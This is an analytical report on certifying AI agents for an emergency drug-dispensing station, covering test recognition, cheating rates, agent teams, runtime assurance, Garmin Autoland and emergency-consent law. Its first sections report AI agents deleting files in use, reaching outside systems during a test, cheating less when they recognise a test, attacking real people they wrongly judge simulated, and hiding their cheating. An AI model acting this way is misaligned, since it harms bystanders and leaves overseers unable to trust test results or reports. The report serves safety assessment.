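The station device can give a drug or withhold it. A general-purpose AI agent running the whole station during an outage would have access to the drug store, the generator and the staff's messages, and could take far more actions than any team could list. The hazard analysis would then have no natural stopping point, even though every later test depends on it.

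AI agents already find harmful ways to do ordinary jobs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free space in a shared software store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once accidentally misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. AISI's mistake had in effect injected a fault, which revealed behaviour that a working test would not have shown.

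### When the model recognises the test

Test results are useful only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Monitoring the model in use may not make up for this. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by having a model classify finished transcripts. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, often made the tests recognisable. On every measure of test awareness, replayed real conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of actual use. This strongly supports using replay and shadow mode, where the situations are real. But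 replay misses rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replayed ones.

It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. In the previous version of the model, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, an assessor who had run only the labelled version would have seen about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without the label.

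*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of the related Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

Simulating an emergency could make a model behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it judges that its actions have no consequences. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that such people were simulated. The model also frequently attacked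 in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

Systems meant for emergencies are especially at risk of mistaking a real event for a test and acting as though nobody could get hurt. During a real outage, an agent could face a dying patient, a dead radio and a locked drug cabinet, which together look very much like a scenario a tester would invent.

A certificate that relies on tests of a model that may recognise them should state how often the model treated the tests as tests, and how its behaviour changed when testers added or removed the cues. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use, and warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Sometimes an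 assessor should decline to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

### Cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. An agent cheats if it satisfies the check without doing the job, or breaks the rules to do it. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

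A rate of 62.8% should rule a model out for work that nobody can supervise. A rate of 0.8% is harder to interpret because it is an average. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same score. If that scenario resembled the emergency, the average would greatly understate the risk. A certificate could instead set a target for each kind of task, as the defibrillator goals do for each heart rhythm.

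Measured cheating rates also depend on who wrote the test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's scenarios. On the unfinished benchmark that peralice helped to build, the figures were about 10% and 30%. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Most of the models would not admit it afterwards. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

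An authority can't take such a percentage as the rate to expect in an emergency, but it can conclude that a pass mark means little until someone has examined how the agent passed. Assessors need checks that the agent can't see, and they shouldn't accept the agent's account of what it did.

### Why teams of agents check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning AI Teams* why it is also unsafe to certify a team of agents based on tests of a single agent. They asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test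 patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The single agent and the team therefore each had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams of agents made worse choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 with the two least capable models. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Results from one agent, or from one task, therefore did not predict how a team would do.

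The transcripts suggest that the difference arose because each programmer kept to its own module. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem once they had noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference on the sepsis task, but explained the difference on the news task less well. Keeping to an assigned job, which is usually sensible, left nobody responsible for the whole program. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The experiments used only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

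Cheating can also spread within a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat.

A certificate for a team of agents should state how many there are, their roles and which one is responsible for safety, and it should lapse if any of these change. Testers can adapt fault injection by planting a cheat in the team's shared records and counting how many agents copy it. Hawkins and colleagues do not cover the additional problems of systems that work together, so the team's developer would have to build that part of the safety case without their patterns.

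### What no certifier can do

Better tests would solve some of these problems, but one limit will remain. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove that no procedure can take the description of any system from a sufficiently general class and always answer correctly whether it will keep to its goal for ever. The proof works by building systems that are as hard to judge as any computer program:

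1. Take any program and any input to it.
2. Build an agent that runs a simulation of that program, one instruction at a time, and pursues the right goal as long as the program is still running.
3. If the program ever stops, the agent switches permanently to a wrong goal.
4. The agent is therefore safe for ever exactly when the program never stops. A perfect certifier could determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can.

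Combining several automated certifiers doesn't get around the theorem, because the combination is itself an automated certifier. But the theorem rules out only a certifier that handles every system in the class, covers an unlimited future, always gives an answer and is never wrong, and certification can do without each of these properties.

An authority can grant permission for a year, so it doesn't need to know how the system will behave indefinitely. Under the theorem, a certifier can check any fixed number of steps by simulating them. This is easier in the theorem's fixed environment than at a station, where the assessor has to cover many possible patients and storms.

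The authority can also restrict the class of components it certifies. The syringe lock has 24 combinations of signals, so engineers can check them all. But a component with only 100 bits of memory can have about 10³⁰ states, which is too many to check individually. The component therefore has to be small, or its designers have to give it a structure that makes a proof possible. This favours putting the dangerous action behind a simple lock, even when a general-purpose model recommends it.

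Finally, a certifier may be allowed to answer "cannot tell" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", so that it can be right whenever it gives a verdict. A certifier that always answered "cannot tell" would never be wrong but would be useless, so a certifier's value depends on how many worthwhile systems it can clear. If the authority refuses certification when the answer is "cannot tell", developers have a reason to build systems simple enough to judge.

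Li and colleagues also prove a result that applies to small systems. If two runs leave identical records but the system has departed from its goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only those records can't classify both correctly. Likewise, if two patients have identical readings but only one needs the drug, the station device will be wrong about one of them however long anyone tests it, unless the developer adds a sensor that can tell them apart.

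## Limiting what the system may do on its own

A simple lock on a dangerous action limits the damage that a flawed judgement can do. The authority still has to decide when the lock may open, what the system may do while it is open, and who can close it again. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), by Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, distinguishes being able to make a decision from being authorised to make it. Yi proposes sorting decisions into those that may be automated, those a person must confirm, and emergency decisions that the machine may make alone and people review afterwards.

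For that last group, designers must choose what triggers the system's authority, which actions it covers, when it ends and how control returns to a person. Mistakes in these choices lead to false activation (the system takes over although a person could have acted), missed activation (it stays idle when nobody could act) or failure to yield (it keeps control after a person is ready to take over). Garmin's Autoland is a useful case because regulators have certified it and it has since landed an aircraft in a real emergency.

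### What regulators certified

In 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew, then crashed, killing all six people aboard. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, that accident directly inspired Garmin's Autoland. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the system in May 2020. Daleo (2026) reported in October, in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, that more than 2,500 aircraft had it.

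Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, but their systems need double or triple redundancy and specially equipped airports. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that meeting the airliners' one-in-a-billion failure target would have made Autoland impractical for small aircraft. Garmin argued that a system used only after a pilot had collapsed could be allowed to be less reliable, because without it such flights usually end badly. The FAA and its European counterpart generally agreed. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would disclose which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

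This argument depends on whether the crew can still fly. Suppose, with invented figures, that Autoland failed to land safely once in 1,000 activations. It would save nearly every flight whose crew was unconscious, but it would make a crash ten times as likely if the crew were fit and would themselves fail only once in 10,000 landings. The King Air's approved flight manual therefore limits Autoland to emergencies that result from pilot incapacitation.

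### From the trigger to the runway

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the British regulator, describes how the system works:

1. A pilot or passenger presses a button, or the system starts by itself after a loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight or a long period without pilot input.
2. It waits before taking control so that someone can cancel. The wait is up to 10 seconds after a button press and two minutes after an automatic start.
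3. It transmits an emergency code, announces itself by radio and notifies Garmin by satellite. Unless terrain is close, it flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic.
4. It ranks the airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining endurance if that is less. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists weather, wind, runway length and the presence of a control tower among the factors. The airport must have a published satellite-guided approach.
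5. It flies the approach, circling first if it needs to lose height. Satellite positioning and a radio altimeter tell it when to raise the nose for touchdown. It then brakes to a stop on the runway and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

Autoland can't detect other aircraft, and it will not abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway. With older software, it may choose a closed runway. Its safety therefore depends on controllers and other pilots keeping its path clear, which they can do only if its radio messages contain the information they need.

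### The first real emergency

The King Air that lost cabin pressure on 20 December 2025 was built in 1984, and a workshop had added Autoland ten months before the flight, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. It left Aspen at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the pressure dropped rapidly, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. An automatic descent mode engaged, then Autoland, and the aircraft was on the ground near Denver at 2:19 p.m.

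The operator said the pilots left the system on because the aircraft was in cloud and ice over mountains and nobody knew why it had lost pressure. AIN reported that the operator also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. One of the pilots said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. They would have had to cancel Autoland entirely to use another.

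Meanwhile, the automatic voice kept reporting "pilot incapacitation". The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio and closed the airport to other traffic. AVweb repeated the error in the headline of *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* before updating the story. The German technology site heise also had to correct its article, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, which had reported that a pilot had lost consciousness.

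AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the FAA had opened an investigation and that the NTSB was collecting information to decide whether to do the same. Neither agency appears to have published findings since, so the account of what happened in the cockpit comes mostly from a statement by the operator, which had an interest in defending its crew.

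The landing remains the only recorded real activation. One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence, so the evidence for Autoland's reliability still comes from Garmin's flight tests and failure analysis. The Denver flight is more useful for understanding the trigger, because it exposed a situation that the designers had thought about less.

### What should start the authority

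Autoland infers incapacity partly from silence. According to the FAA's overview, it checks for a response from the pilot after an emergency descent and activates if it gets none. The software can't distinguish pilots who choose not to intervene from pilots who have fainted. A screen that offered "I have control" and "I am able to fly, continue landing" would separate the two, because only unconscious or very busy pilots would leave it unanswered.

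Dassault's business jets have a more modest system whose trigger doesn't depend on the pilot's condition. With the autopilot on and the aircraft above 30,000 feet, it activates when the air in the cabin is as thin as at 9,700 feet, according to *C.5.9 ATM Consideration*, a paper from IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation. The jet then turns left and descends to 15,000 feet. The descent helps whether or not the pilots are conscious, so being wrong about their condition does little harm. A trigger has to be more accurate when the action it starts would be harmful in the wrong circumstances.

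The announcement should report what the system has measured. Autoland's first scripted message says only that the aircraft has activated an emergency landing system, which is always true. The second presents the pilot's incapacitation as a fact. Garmin could replace that with "no response from pilot", or with "passenger activation" if someone in the cabin pressed the button.

Controllers would send the same ambulance if the message were "no response from pilot", and they would be more inclined to believe a pilot who then came on the radio. If false alarms become common, people may also start to doubt the true ones. A blunter message does help controllers clear a runway quickly, and sending an ambulance that isn't needed does little harm. The Civil Aviation Authority tells controllers to assume a medical emergency whenever Autoland is active.

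At the invented stations, the device's benefit depends on a trigger that rarely activates it while the link works. For every 1,000 fair-weather emergencies, a doctor would save about 57 lives compared with treating nobody, the device about 51 and the printed card about 36. A missed activation leaves staff with the card, which loses nearly three times as many lives as a false activation that replaces the doctor with the device. But there are 16 fair-weather outages a year, compared with about 1,760 fair-weather emergencies in which the link works. About 45 false takeovers a year, or 2.6% of those emergencies, would cancel the device's entire advantage over the card.

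The developer can measure the trigger's false-activation rate safely in shadow mode by recording when the trigger would have fired. If a year with 1,960 emergencies produced no false activations, that would put the rate below about 0.15%.

### Which actions, and in what order

Permitting fewer actions limits the harm a false activation can do. The station device needs permission to release one dose of one drug, not access to the whole drug cabinet.

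The system should take the reversible permitted actions first. Autoland flies level for 25 seconds before it turns towards an airport, and a pilot can still cancel at any time. The station device can ask staff to warm the patient's hand, reattach a sensor and repeat the reading before it treats the patient. If the second reading contradicts the first, the device has avoided an irreversible injection by waiting a minute.

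But waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who needs the drug may deteriorate during repeat readings, and a system that always preferred reversible steps could keep taking readings until the patient died. Designers need to limit the time spent on reversible steps, based on how quickly the treatment loses its effect. When time runs out, the device either acts or tells staff to use the card. Without a limit, the records would show excessive caution as a missed activation.

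### Runtime assurance

Engineers can let a complex controller act freely as long as a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe. This arrangement is called runtime assurance, and Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes an influential version. A monitor compares the machine's state with a safety boundary and switches control to the backup if the complex controller is about to cross it. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not everything the complex controller might do.

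The boundary has to leave the backup enough room to succeed. For a vehicle whose backup is to brake, the monitor must switch when the distance to an obstacle falls to

d = v × t + v² / (2a) + e,

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes work, a the deceleration and e the largest error in the measured distance. Take an invented vehicle moving at 10 metres per second, with a half-second delay, braking at 4 metres per second squared and a possible error of 2 metres. The boundary is 5 + 12.5 + 2, or 19.5 metres. A boundary of 15 metres could allow a crash, while one of 40 metres would make the vehicle brake needlessly all day.

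Fighter aircraft use the same arrangement, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn. By the early 2020s the US Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

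Fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground, and they would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not impeding the pilot and third to preventing collisions. Test pilots flew towards terrain to establish when they would pull up, and engineers set the system to act later than that, within about a second and a half of the last possible moment. An alert pilot has nearly always acted by then, so the system rarely activates needlessly. But acting so late leaves little room for an error in the map, so the designers accepted a slightly higher risk of failing to prevent a crash in order to avoid many needless activations. The pilot can also override the manoeuvre.

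The backup for a rocket that strays off course is to destroy it. Range safety officers used to watch each launch and send the destruct command themselves. SpaceX first relied on an onboard system for that decision in an operational launch in 2017. The software compares the rocket's position with limits that safety analysts loaded before the flight, and ends the flight if the rocket crosses them. Activating the system by mistake destroys a healthy rocket and its cargo, but failing to activate it when needed could drop debris on a town. Destruction is the safe action only when nobody is on board; if there is a crew, the capsule must get clear first.

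The backup action can also fail even when its trigger works. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the flight termination system fired its explosives, but the rocket held together for roughly 40 more seconds. The operator therefore has to test the backup action as thoroughly as the trigger.

All these systems depend on a simple action that is still safe when the monitor switches to it. A car can brake and a fighter can pull up, but Autoland has no such action when it loses its satellite signal. The aircraft flies straight ahead and waits for the signal to return before trying to land, which it can do only while it has fuel.

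The station device is in a worse position. Its simplest backups, treating nobody and treating everybody, both lead to more deaths than the card does. A monitor would also have to recognise that a patient was about to get the wrong treatment. If a simple program could do that, the stations could use it instead of the device.

Runtime assurance can still detect problems that are easy to measure, such as a storm, a loose sensor or a second dose, and then close the lock and direct staff to the card. This backup saves more lives than doing nothing, but it is far from safe.

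### Ending the authority and handing back control

Rocket engineers design onboard software to lose its power to destroy the rocket once the rocket can no longer endanger people below, usually when it reaches orbit. Safety analysts also calculate how long a rocket could fly after losing its position data before it might threaten a populated area, and that period limits how long it may continue without the data.

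Returning control to a person is harder to arrange because the person has to be ready for it. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX could override pilots by commanding another nose-down movement seconds after they had corrected an unwanted one. Autoland, by contrast, gives up control when someone presses the autopilot disconnect button. *Emergency Autoland*, from the European regulator EASA, explains that a pilot who recovers from lack of oxygen can take back control at any time.

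A system can also give up control too easily. Pilots short of oxygen often feel well while their judgement is impaired, and such a pilot could cancel a good automatic landing. Straub also worried about "frantic passengers", so Garmin designed a touchscreen that lets passengers talk to controllers while keeping their hands away from the flight controls. Even with these dangers, requiring a clear, deliberate action from the person before the system gives up control is a better compromise than letting the system judge whether a pilot is fit, because a wrong judgement would lock out someone who could save the flight.

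The Denver crew would have benefited from being able to take back only some of the control. They could reasonably have wanted to use the radio while Autoland continued to fly. They also needed to know Autoland's limits to supervise it, but the flight manual supplement doesn't mention that the system cannot abandon a landing. The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame for using Autoland if the flight had ended badly.

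If a satellite link at the stations drops and returns every minute, authority could pass back and forth between the doctor and the device until neither was in charge. The device should lose the power to inject as soon as the link returns, but keep displaying its readings while the doctor catches up. It should have to wait again before regaining that power. A link that returns for ten seconds without carrying a doctor's reply should not restart the wait, or a patient could go untreated throughout a long outage.

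### When a lost link should mean less authority

Losing contact with a doctor gives the station device the authority to act. The US military has applied the opposite rule to some weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are supposed to engage only targets chosen by a person. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, required that, if communications failed, those on unmanned platforms not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

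The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its policy section doesn't repeat that sentence where it discusses semi-autonomous weapons, but it sets a broader limit. Weapons must complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator, which means it must stop if the link is down. Under this rule, an autonomous weapon that stays within its limits may continue without contact.

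The wording may change again. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no updated text appears to have become public by December.

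Weapons should be treated differently for two reasons. First, if the station device does nothing, a dying patient goes untreated, whereas a weapon that holds fire usually spares the people it would have hit. Second, an enemy can cut communications. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive itself lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. If a weapon were allowed to do more on its own after losing its link, an enemy could trigger that autonomy by jamming the signal.

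Limiting a system's autonomy can be dangerous in war too, since a defence that switches off when jammed may leave a ship's crew exposed to incoming missiles. The directive partly allows for this by exempting certain defensive weapons from senior review when they intercept fast or massed attacks, but only if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people.

The same weakness exists on a smaller scale at the stations. Someone who wanted the drug, or who found the doctors slow, could unplug the satellite dish. Before the device acts on a dead link, staff should therefore have to confirm that they cannot reach a doctor.

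### An authority specification for the station device

The invented specification below keeps the syringe lock's four signals. The lock treats the link as down only when both automatic checks and a member of staff agree. The three-minute wait assumes that a delay this short does not weaken the drug, which the developer would have to show. The 55% threshold allows for estimates up to ten percentage points too high.

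| Point | Rule (invented example) | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted conditions | Fair weather, working sensors, one patient connected | The device acts in a storm or on mixed readings |
| Start | The modem reports no link, a test message gets no reply, and staff confirm that no doctor has answered for three minutes | False activation: a doctor was reachable. Missed activation: staff were too busy to confirm |
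| Permitted actions | Take readings, instruct staff, release one fixed dose of one drug | Any other drug, a changed dose or a second injection |
| Reversible steps first | Check the sensor and repeat the reading, for at most two minutes | An injection after one bad reading, or endless checking |
| Decision | Release the dose only if the estimated chance that the patient needs it is above 55% | Outcomes do not match the estimates |
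| Unsure or outside conditions | Keep the lock closed and direct staff to the printed card | Staff wait for the device and do nothing |
| Announcement | State the facts: "No doctor has answered for three minutes. Dose in 20 seconds. Press stop to prevent it." | The device announces a cause it has not measured |
| Stop | Anyone present can press stop; only a doctor can lift it | Refusal to yield, or an accidental press that leaves staff with the card |
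| End | The lock closes after one dose, when a doctor answers, when the link returns, or 30 minutes after the start | The lock stays open after any of these |
| Return to the doctor | Show the readings, the estimate and the time of any dose before the doctor gives an order | The doctor orders a dose the patient has already had |
| Link drops again | Wait another three minutes, unless no doctor replied while the link was up | Authority passes back and forth, or nobody has it |
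| Changes | The device cannot alter these rules or extend its own time | Any difference between the approved rules and those in use |

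## Settling consent for people who cannot be asked

The station device may follow every rule in its specification and still inject a drug into someone who never agreed to take it. In ordinary medicine, a doctor needs the patient's consent, so the doctor has to explain the treatment and what could go wrong, and the patient can weigh the risks by their own values before accepting or refusing. In an emergency, the patient may be unconscious or too frightened to follow the explanation, and relatives may not answer the phone in time for the treatment to work.

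Doctors generally presume that an unconscious patient would want standard treatment. Presuming that the patient would want an unproven treatment is much harder to justify, so emergency research needs other safeguards.

### What takes the place of consent

Section 50.24, the FDA's exception for emergency research, applies only where existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and there is no time to ask. The text in the eCFR requires other protections in return:

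- **Before the study**, researchers consult representatives of the communities that the patients will come from. They also tell those communities publicly about the plan, its risks and its expected benefits.
- **During the study**, an independent committee monitors the data. If researchers can't reach a legal representative in time, they try to reach a relative and ask whether he or she objects.
- **After enrolment**, researchers inform the patient as soon as feasible, or a representative or relative if the patient is still incapacitated. That person can end the patient's participation without penalty. If the patient has died, the family should still receive the information.

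The rule requires researchers to consult the community but not to get its agreement. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in a trial comparing two common sedatives in 2,365 patients who needed a breathing tube. Staff surveyed 789 people in hospital waiting rooms, and about 240 more attended town halls or small discussion groups. Their comments led to changes in the patient documents and study staff training. Social media advertisements received 1.2 million views, and a website explained how to get a bracelet that would keep the wearer out of the trial. The consultation and publicity cost about $18,822 per site, not counting the coordinating centre's work.

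View counts overstate reach. At the five sites that counted clicks, only about 1.4% of views led to one. In *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020) measured reach by interviewing people already enrolled in a trial that gave plasma, the liquid part of blood, to badly bleeding patients in air ambulances. In 93 interviews with patients and relatives, nobody recalled hearing about the trial beforehand or knowing that they could opt out, and 8.6% said they would have opted out had they known. The interviews took place about three and a half years after the injury, so some people may have forgotten hearing about the trial.

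### How many people accept being enrolled

Of those interviewed, 90.3% were glad to have been in the plasma trial. They may not be typical, since many patients and relatives did not take part and only nine interviews were with relatives of patients who had died. The result of the trial also affected their views. Before hearing it, 88.2% approved of their own enrolment without consent. When the interviewer asked them to imagine that the plasma had not helped, 79.6% approved.

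Approval in surveys conducted before trials depends heavily on the question, so a sponsor can seek a favourable answer by choosing what to ask. In *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019) collected answers from 42,448 people about 27 trials. Of the respondents, 86.5% would accept such a trial in their community and 73.0% would accept being enrolled themselves, but only 58.4% approved of skipping consent in principle.

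The surveys also underrepresented the people most likely to become patients. African Americans made up 16.7% of Americans surveyed but 29.3% of those enrolled at American sites, and men made up 42.9% of those surveyed but 65.6% of those enrolled. Groups with more African American or male respondents tended to approve less, so the surveys probably overstate support among the people the trials enrolled.

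People who can answer usually want to be asked for consent. Heart attack patients are often awake, and in *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction*, 68% wanted researchers to consult them before including them in a study, while only 5% preferred to give consent afterwards.

### The PolyHeme trial

PolyHeme was a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from expired human blood. The company tested it under section 50.24 on 714 injured patients who were in shock, mostly from loss of blood. The trial had two stages:

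1. In the ambulance, crews gave patients either PolyHeme or salt water, chosen at random. Ambulances generally carried no blood, and salt water can't carry oxygen.
2. In hospital, patients in the salt-water group received donated blood if they needed it. The others stayed on PolyHeme, up to six units, for as long as 12 hours before they could receive blood.

Hospital staff tried to get consent for the second stage, but patients stayed in the study unless they or their representatives formally withdrew.

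The bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson objected to the second stage in an open letter, which Grassley (2006), then chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, forwarded to the FDA. They supported research without prior consent and accepted the ambulance stage. But they argued that patients no longer lacked a satisfactory option once they reached a hospital that had blood, the standard treatment. The three would have allowed the hospital comparison only with patients who had consented.

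They also questioned who would benefit, since civilians were taking an extra risk largely for the sake of soldiers. The 12 hours imitated a battlefield from which nobody could evacuate the wounded, but in the cities where the trial took place, the median journey to hospital took 26 minutes, according to the 2026 review *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*.

Northfield's spokeswoman replied, in Agres's *Controversial blood trial continues*, that the study met the rule's criteria and that growing evidence linked early blood transfusions to harm. That evidence was a good reason to compare PolyHeme with blood, but a weak one for doing so without consent. If "unsatisfactory" covered every treatment with side effects, researchers could avoid consent in almost any emergency.

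Lepley, writing for Virginia Commonwealth University, one of the trial's sites, reports that 46 of 349 patients on PolyHeme died (13.2%), compared with 36 of 365 in the other group (9.9%). The difference could be due to chance, since the results are consistent with anything from about one fewer death per 100 patients on PolyHeme to eight more. FDAnews' *DEATHS REPORTED AMONG PATIENTS GIVEN NORTHFIELD'S BLOOD SUBSTITUTE* cites Northfield as saying that most of the additional deaths seemed to involve patients whom the trial's own rules should have excluded. The FDA refused to approve PolyHeme in May 2009 and the company filed for bankruptcy, according to an earlier review, *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers*. The ethical objection would stand even if the PolyHeme patients had done better, because researchers had withheld a standard treatment from people who had not agreed to go without it.

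Several ethics boards had noticed the problem and withheld approval. Section 50.24 requires a sponsor to tell the FDA and other boards reviewing the study when a board refuses it on such grounds. Kipnis and his co-authors could not confirm that the FDA or the other boards had learned of the refusals. An AI developer could likewise take a rejected device to another authority, so an authority should require applicants to disclose earlier refusals.

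At the invented stations, the return of the satellite link corresponds to arrival at the hospital. The device's lock closes at that point, and any waiver of consent should end then too. The developer must not ask the doctor to delay another treatment to measure the effect of the first.

### The anthrax vaccine

Patients in the PolyHeme trial could refuse once they were able to speak, but US troops had less choice about the anthrax vaccine. In December 1997 the military launched a programme to vaccinate all 2.5 million active and reserve personnel. The FDA had approved the vaccine against anthrax caught through the skin, but the military feared an attack with airborne spores. *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, by Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, reports that within two years the military had discharged at least 24 people under "other than honorable conditions" for refusing.

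In 2003, six service members sued over the military's anthrax vaccination programme. A federal court halted the programme because the military had obtained neither each person's consent nor a waiver from the President. Eight days later the FDA classified the vaccine as safe and effective against anthrax by any route of exposure, but the court overturned that decision because the agency had not followed its own procedures.

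Congress created the emergency use authorization in 2004, during this dispute, and the FDA used its first one to let the anthrax programme resume. This time, troops could refuse without punishment. After the FDA followed the proper procedure and reaffirmed in December 2005 that the vaccine worked against inhaled anthrax, the military made it compulsory again for some personnel. The President can also waive the requirement to tell troops that they may refuse an emergency product, if the waiver serves national security.

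The station operator cannot use the military's best argument for compulsion, that a unit depends on its members staying fit, because a worker who refuses the device puts nobody else at risk. If the operator made acceptance a condition of employment, a worker's signature would show only that they needed the job.

### People who can agree beforehand

A pilot can tell passengers about Autoland before take-off, and an operator can tell workers about the station device before they start work. Few passengers would object to an automatic landing if the pilot collapsed, but they should still hear about it because one of them may have to press the button.

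The station worker has more to think about, because the device can kill someone who did not need treatment. In fair-weather outages, about 49 of every 1,000 patients would die with the device and about 64 with the printed card. The device treats 92% of patients who need the drug, compared with 80% for the card, and wrongly treats 8% of those who don't, compared with 25%. Workers therefore don't have to accept worse odds for someone else's benefit, whether or not they turn out to need the drug.

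Section 50.24 would arguably require the operator to ask its workers for consent in advance. One of its conditions for waiving consent is that researchers have no reasonable way to identify the people likely to become eligible. The operator has a list of its workers and can easily ask them all, although a lawyer could argue that the condition is met because any one worker is unlikely to fall ill during an outage.

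Asking people for consent in advance is worthwhile because those who object strongly will usually say so. However, critics point out that people sign forms without reading them, and that a healthy person may not know what they will want when they are ill. A signature is particularly weak evidence if it is two years old and the software has been updated four times since. These are reasons to keep the form short, repeat it after major changes, and ask again if the patient is awake.

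Respecting refusals would cause few extra deaths. If one patient a year had refused the device and staff used the card instead, there would be about one extra death across the stations every 65 years.

### Patients nobody could ask

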